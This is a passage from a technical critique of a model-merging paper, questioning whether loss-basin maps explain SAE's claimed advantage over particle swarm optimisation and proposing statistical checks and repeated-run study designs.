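where s is each model's score on sampled training problems and ω is a bonus based on the sparsity of its layer. The pruning rate climbs and resets in cycles over 12 steps. Where one model has a zero and the other doesn't, the offspring gets a scaled-down copy of the other's weight.

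The rival method is particle swarm optimisation, or PSO, as Zhang, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *PSO-Merging*, adapted it. Their swarm starts with the parents, the base model and randomly thinned versions of the parents. Each model θ then moves by a velocity v:

v ← 0.2v + 2r₁(θ_best − θ) + 2r₂(θ_own − θ)

θ ← θ + v.

Here θ_best is the best-scoring model found so far, θ_own is this model's best earlier position, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. PSO returns the best-scoring model the swarm reached. If nothing beats the best starting model, it returns that model unchanged.

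### What the basins are meant to explain

The appendix shows six maps, three for each benchmark. The GSM8K (school mathematics) maps cover the mathematics parent, the SAE merge and the PSO merge. The MMLU-ProX (multilingual questions) maps cover the multilingual parent and the same two merges.

Zhang and colleagues describe all three models as lying in a low-loss basin on GSM8K. They call the SAE merge's basin more symmetric and smoothly varying, and say the PSO merge's basin closely resembles that of the mathematics parent. On MMLU-ProX, they describe the multilingual parent's surface as anisotropic. They say the PSO merge largely keeps that shape, while the SAE merge has a more regular and isotropic basin. They infer that SAE reshapes the surface around the model, whereas PSO inherits the parent's surface, and offer this as an intuitive explanation for SAE's "more consistent performance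 improvements over PSO".

For that to be right, SAE has to score higher than PSO in the first place.

### The scores

| Merge | GSM8K (1,319 problems) | MMLU-ProX (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.742 | 0.185 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.741 | 0.187 |
| PSO | 0.780 | 0.164 |
| SAE, default settings | 0.782 | 0.168 |
| SAE, sparsity scored layer by layer | 0.775 | 0.182 |
| SAE, wider range of pruning rates | 0.798 | 0.170 |

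The best SAE run solved 1,053 GSM8K problems and PSO solved 1,029, a gap of 24. On MMLU-ProX the gap is 6 questions.

Miller (2024) explains how to judge such gaps in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two models tested separately, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

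- On GSM8K the errors are 0.0110 for SAE and 0.0114 for PSO, which combine to 0.0159. The gap of 0.0182 is 1.15 standard errors.
- On MMLU-ProX they are 0.0119 and 0.0117, which combine to 0.0167. The gap of 0.006 is 0.36 standard errors.

A gap usually needs to be about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Both models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would be more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to one model's standard error. By that rule, the GSM8K gap is about 1.6 standard errors and the MMLU-ProX gap about 0.5. The saved answers would give the exact figure for GSM8K. A lead of 24 problems is significant at the 5% level if there are at most about 150 problems that only one model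 solved, but Wang's rule implies about 220.

The error for MMLU-ProX could be larger than this. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the same 11,829 questions into 29 languages. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 items in proportion to language, or about 34 per language, but don't say whether each language got the same 34 questions. A model that fails a question in French will often fail it in German too, so if the questions were the same, the sample contains much less information than 1,000 separate questions. Miller measured this effect on a mathematics test in ten languages and found that allowing for it made the standard error 1.9 times as large. MMLU-ProX questions also have ten answer options, so guessing scores about 0.10, and all of these merges score less than 0.09 above that.

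Another problem with the row for the best SAE run is that it is the best of 12 SAE configurations in the paper's tables. Four beat the standard PSO run on both tests, five lost to it only on GSM8K, and three lost to it only on MMLU-ProX. The 12 GSM8K scores have a mean of 0.779 and a standard deviation of 0.011. The highest of 12 draws from a normal distribution with those values would typically be about 0.797, almost exactly what the winning configuration scored. Zhang and colleagues mention no separate validation set for choosing it.

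They also ran PSO with three population sizes. Those runs averaged 0.782 on GSM8K and 0.164 on MMLU-ProX, compared with 0.779 and 0.170 for the 12 SAE configurations. Some of the SAE configurations deliberately depart from the recommended settings, which puts SAE at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Still, SAE shows no clear advantage on mathematics, and one more set of questions could reverse its small advantage on the multilingual test.

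The plain average complicates the basin-shape explanation. On MMLU-ProX it beat the best SAE run by 15 questions, more than twice SAE's 6-question lead over PSO. That gap is also within sampling error (0.9 standard errors), but to explain the smaller lead by basin shape, the paper would also need to map the plain average's basin, which it doesn't do.

The gain on GSM8K does hold up. The best SAE run beat the plain average by 3.4 standard errors and PSO beat it by 2.3, so searching for a mixture probably gave better mathematics performance than averaging. The paper doesn't give the parents' scores, so we can't tell whether either search improved on the mathematics parent.

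### The curvature maps

The main text has a second kind of map, which colours each point of the plane by

|λ_min| / |λ_max|,

cut off at 0.5, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Li and colleagues introduced this map as a check for hidden negative curvature. A value near zero means that any negative curvature is negligible beside the largest positive curvature, so low values indicate a nearly convex surface.

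Zhang and colleagues call the score "convexity" and, in the text, describe the bright cells as high-convexity. According to their captions, however, brighter cells mean relatively stronger non-convexity, and the formula matches the captions. They also write that the SAE merge has more contiguous regions, which they take as a sign of a smoother surface. That could be right if those regions are dark, but if they are bright, the SAE merge is surrounded by larger connected areas of strong negative curvature.

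The ratio can mislead even when it is labelled correctly. It is 0.01 when the eigenvalues are −1 and 100, and 0.5, the brightest value on the map, when they are −1 and 2. The negative curvature is the same in both cases. Only the largest positive curvature differs, and a fall from 100 to 2 would normally count as flattening.

The meaning of the score also depends on which Hessian the eigenvalues came from. Li and colleagues used the full one. Zhang and colleagues say only that they computed the score from Hessian spectra. If they used the 2 by 2 Hessian of the slice, a round bowl with curvatures 3 and 3 would have a ratio of 1 and get the brightest colour, and so would a saddle with curvatures 3 and −3. A stretched bowl with curvatures 3 and 0.03 would be dark. Bright cells could then mean either roundness or non-convexity.

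Isolated bright cells may be numerical errors. The extreme eigenvalues of a smooth surface change continuously, so a single bright cell among dark ones means either that the grid is too coarse to capture the changes or that the estimate hadn't converged there. Repeating the estimate at a few of those cells from a different starting vector would distinguish the two cases. Plotting λ_min and λ_max on separate maps, with the same scales for every model, would remove the other ambiguities.

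### Other reasons for the basins to differ

The appendix figure shows that all the plotted models have a low-loss region around them along the chosen directions, and that the surfaces for the SAE and PSO merges are visibly different. Since the directions are shared, the difference can't come from drawing different directions for each model. This is reasonable evidence that the two searches ended in different kinds of regions in the loss landscape.

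To get from there to a claim about the methods, a reader would need several facts that the text and captions don't give:

- how many pairs of random directions Zhang and colleagues tried (the captions refer to one)
- whether each model's own weights set the length of the steps, or one reference model's did
- how many examples they used to compute the loss
- which SAE configuration they plotted, and how many of its weights are zero
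- how many times they ran each search.

Some of this may be in their code, which they say they uploaded to OpenReview.

PSO's merge may look like the mathematics parent because it is close to it. PSO pulls every model towards the best scorer, and the scoring favours mathematics. Each round samples 1,319 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MMLU-ProX, and the paper's formula sums the score over problems, which would make mathematics 87% of the total. If the mathematics parent scored best at the start, the swarm would have gathered around it. In that case the resemblance on GSM8K would reflect where the search stopped, and we could not use it to judge whether PSO inherits geometry in general.

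PSO's basin resembles the multilingual parent's on the MMLU-ProX maps, which seems to count against this, but the figure has no MMLU-ProX map of the mathematics parent for comparison. With He and colleagues' batch size of 128 and two passes through the data, the multilingual parent had only about 93 updates, compared with more than 9,000 for the mathematics parent, so it has probably barely moved from the base model. Both parents may have kept the base model's stretched surface on multilingual questions, in which case a merge near either of them would show it.

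The SAE merge's basin may also look unusual because pruning left the merge much further from both parents than the PSO merge is. Fine-tuning usually changes weights little compared with their size, so the base model, the parents and any ordinary mixture of them are close together on a normalised map, but pruning can move a model much further. If a filter's weights follow a bell curve, setting the smallest 60% to zero moves the filter by 36% of its own norm. Mixing the result evenly with an unpruned copy still leaves it 18% away from where it started. If distance is the cause, pruning a parent without any merging might produce the same picture.

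If step length is scaled to each model's own weights, pruning also shortens the steps, which could have widened SAE's basin or changed its roundness. The size of this effect depends on how many weights were set to zero. If the weights follow a bell curve, zeroing only the quarter with the smallest magnitudes would barely matter, since it lowers the norm by less than half a percent.

The single pair of directions may also have favoured SAE by chance. When a few directions dominate the curvature, the model with less isotropic curvature can easily show rounder contours in a single slice.

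### Checks on the models that already exist

The cheapest check needs no data at all. Take A as the mathematics parent, B as the multilingual parent, Δ = θ_B − θ_A, and M as the merged model. Then compute

t = (θ_M − θ_A)ᵀΔ / ‖Δ‖²

d = ‖θ_M − θ_A − tΔ‖.

The first number gives the merge's position along the line between the parents, from 0 at A to 1 at B, and the second gives its distance from that line. If the parents were 10 units apart and the PSO merge had t = 0.1 and d = 1, it would be close to the mathematics parent, and that would be enough to explain its matching map. If the SAE merge had d = 11, it would be further from the line than the parents are from each other, and pruning would be the most likely cause. The same script can count the zeros and print the norm of each layer.

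The next step is to measure the loss along a straight line from each merge to each parent. With 25 points per line, two merges, two parents and two tasks, this takes 200 loss evaluations, fewer than the 441 for a single 21 by 21 map. The lines show whether a merge shares a basin with a parent and whether a better model lies between them, which a random plane would almost certainly miss. For instance, the loss on GSM8K might fall steadily from the SAE merge to the mathematics parent, an improvement that the symmetric bowl around the merge would not show.

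Repeating the comparison with new random directions costs less than it seems, because it doesn't require full maps. For each pair of directions, seven loss values are enough to work out the slice Hessian: the centre, the points at ±h along each direction, and the points (h, h) and (−h, −h). The three-point second difference gives the curvatures A and C along the two directions, and

B ≈ [f(h, h) + f(−h, −h) − 2f(0, 0)] / (2h²) − (A + C)/2.

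Here A again denotes a curvature, not the parent. All draws share the same centre, which needs only one evaluation per model and task, so 20 draws take 121 evaluations for each model on each task, or 968 for both parents and both merges on both tasks. A single 51-by-51 map takes 2,601 evaluations.

To measure "more isotropic", one can compute, for each draw, the relative difference between the two plotted curvatures for SAE minus the same quantity for PSO. Averaging over the draws then gives a number with an error bar. Comparing opposite points also measures symmetry, since f(h, 0) and f(−h, 0) would be equal in a perfectly symmetric basin. It is best to choose h so that the loss rises about as much as at the contour that looks round in the figure, and then to repeat a few draws with h halved.

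The same draws should then be run with two other normalisations, once with the base model's norms for every model and once with the pruned weights held at zero. A useful control is the plain average of the two parents, pruned to have zeros in the same places as the SAE merge. If its basin is as round as SAE's, the evolutionary search contributed little to the roundness. The comparison should also include the unpruned average, because it did better than both searches on MMLU-ProX.

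A useful next step is to measure the Hessian directly. Its trace and effective rank correspond to the width and roundness that readers try to judge by eye, and they don't depend on a single plane. Li and colleagues found the extreme eigenvalues with a Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian without storing the matrix. This is feasible for a 3-billion-weight model at the centre of each map, and computing it at every grid point adds little until the central values are known to be reliable. If Zhang and colleagues' account is right, the SAE merge should have a higher effective rank than the PSO merge on both tasks. If the ranks are similar, the visible difference probably came from the draw of random directions, the normalisation or the surface far from the model.

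### Why the searches have to be repeated

All of the checks so far concern one SAE merge and one PSO merge. Even very precise measurements of these two models can't establish the paper's claim, which is about the methods that produced them.

SAE resamples its problems and pairs its models at random, and PSO draws new random values of r₁ and r₂ at every step. A second run of either method with another seed would produce a different merge, perhaps with a differently shaped basin, and using more random directions doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

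Suppose roundness has a standard deviation of 1 between runs of the same method and also between direction pairs drawn through the same merge. Measuring one merge along 100 pairs estimates the method's average roundness with a standard error of √(1 + 1/100), or about 1. Measuring ten merges along one pair each takes a tenth of the measurements and reduces the error to √(2/10), or about 0.45. Treating the 100 measurements of one merge as independent observations of the method would give an error of 0.1, which is ten times too small. Miller describes the same problem for translated questions. Measurements of the same merge form a cluster, and the number of clusters limits how precisely we can estimate the method's average.

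So the merging run is the unit of evidence. The simplest design runs SAE and PSO in pairs, on the same sampled problems, and records which merge is rounder. If SAE's merge is rounder every time, five pairs give a two-sided p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so at least six pairs are needed to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Repeated runs would also make the score comparison more reliable. If runs of the same configuration vary about as much as the 12 configurations did, six or seven runs per method would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.018 on these GSM8K problems. Most of the computation would go into the searches. With a population of eight, SAE produces four offspring per step, or 48 over 12 steps, and testing each on 1,519 problems requires about 73,000 answers per run.

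### Predicting merges that nobody has scored yet

Even if SAE's basins were reliably rounder and its scores reliably higher, roundness might still be a side effect, since pruning could produce both. Stronger evidence would come from measuring basin roundness for many merges of different parents and testing whether it predicts how much of the parents' performance each merge retains.

The number of merges required depends on how strong the relationship is. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a standard approximation for a true correlation r is

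n ≈ (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

| True correlation | Independent merges needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |
| 0.7 | about 14 |

A correlation of 0.5 would be a good result for a single measurement. Zhou and colleagues combined 28 measurements to get correlations between 0.45 and 0.70, and say that none was predictive enough alone.

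These numbers hold only if roundness is measured without error, and extra directions help by reducing that error. If only a quarter of the variation in single-draw roundness reflected real differences between merges, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25, and detecting it would take about 123 merges. Averaging ten draws per merge would reduce that to about 39, and more draws could reduce it further, but not below 29.

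The merges also have to be independent. MergeBench offers five specialists for each of eight base models, which makes 80 possible pairs, but each specialist appears in four of them. If no specialist may be used twice, each base model yields at most two pairs, which leaves 16 merges in total. Zhou and colleagues handle the overlap by testing their predictor only on pairs that involve a task left out of the fitting. They also found that the most useful predictors differ between merging methods, with an average overlap of 64% among the top five, so a link found with SAE would need testing with other methods.

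The choice of parents also affects how much merged models vary. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tried five merging methods and found that the losses depended significantly on which tasks they merged, but not significantly on the method. A study with many task combinations and one method would therefore show more variation than one with many methods and one pair of parents. The base model also affects how much variation there is to predict. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B that Zhang and colleagues started from, the merging methods in He and colleagues' benchmark retained 92% to 99% of the specialists' performance. On the version without instruction tuning, they retained 57% to 81%.

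A study would also have to compare roundness with other predictors. Cao and colleagues report that differences between the parents' internal representations correlated strongly with merging losses, while several measures of conflict between their weights hardly correlated with them. The merged model's loss on held-out data is an even stronger alternative, because it takes one evaluation and a map takes hundreds. The study should therefore include that loss as a predictor and test whether adding roundness improves predictions on tasks left out of the fitting.
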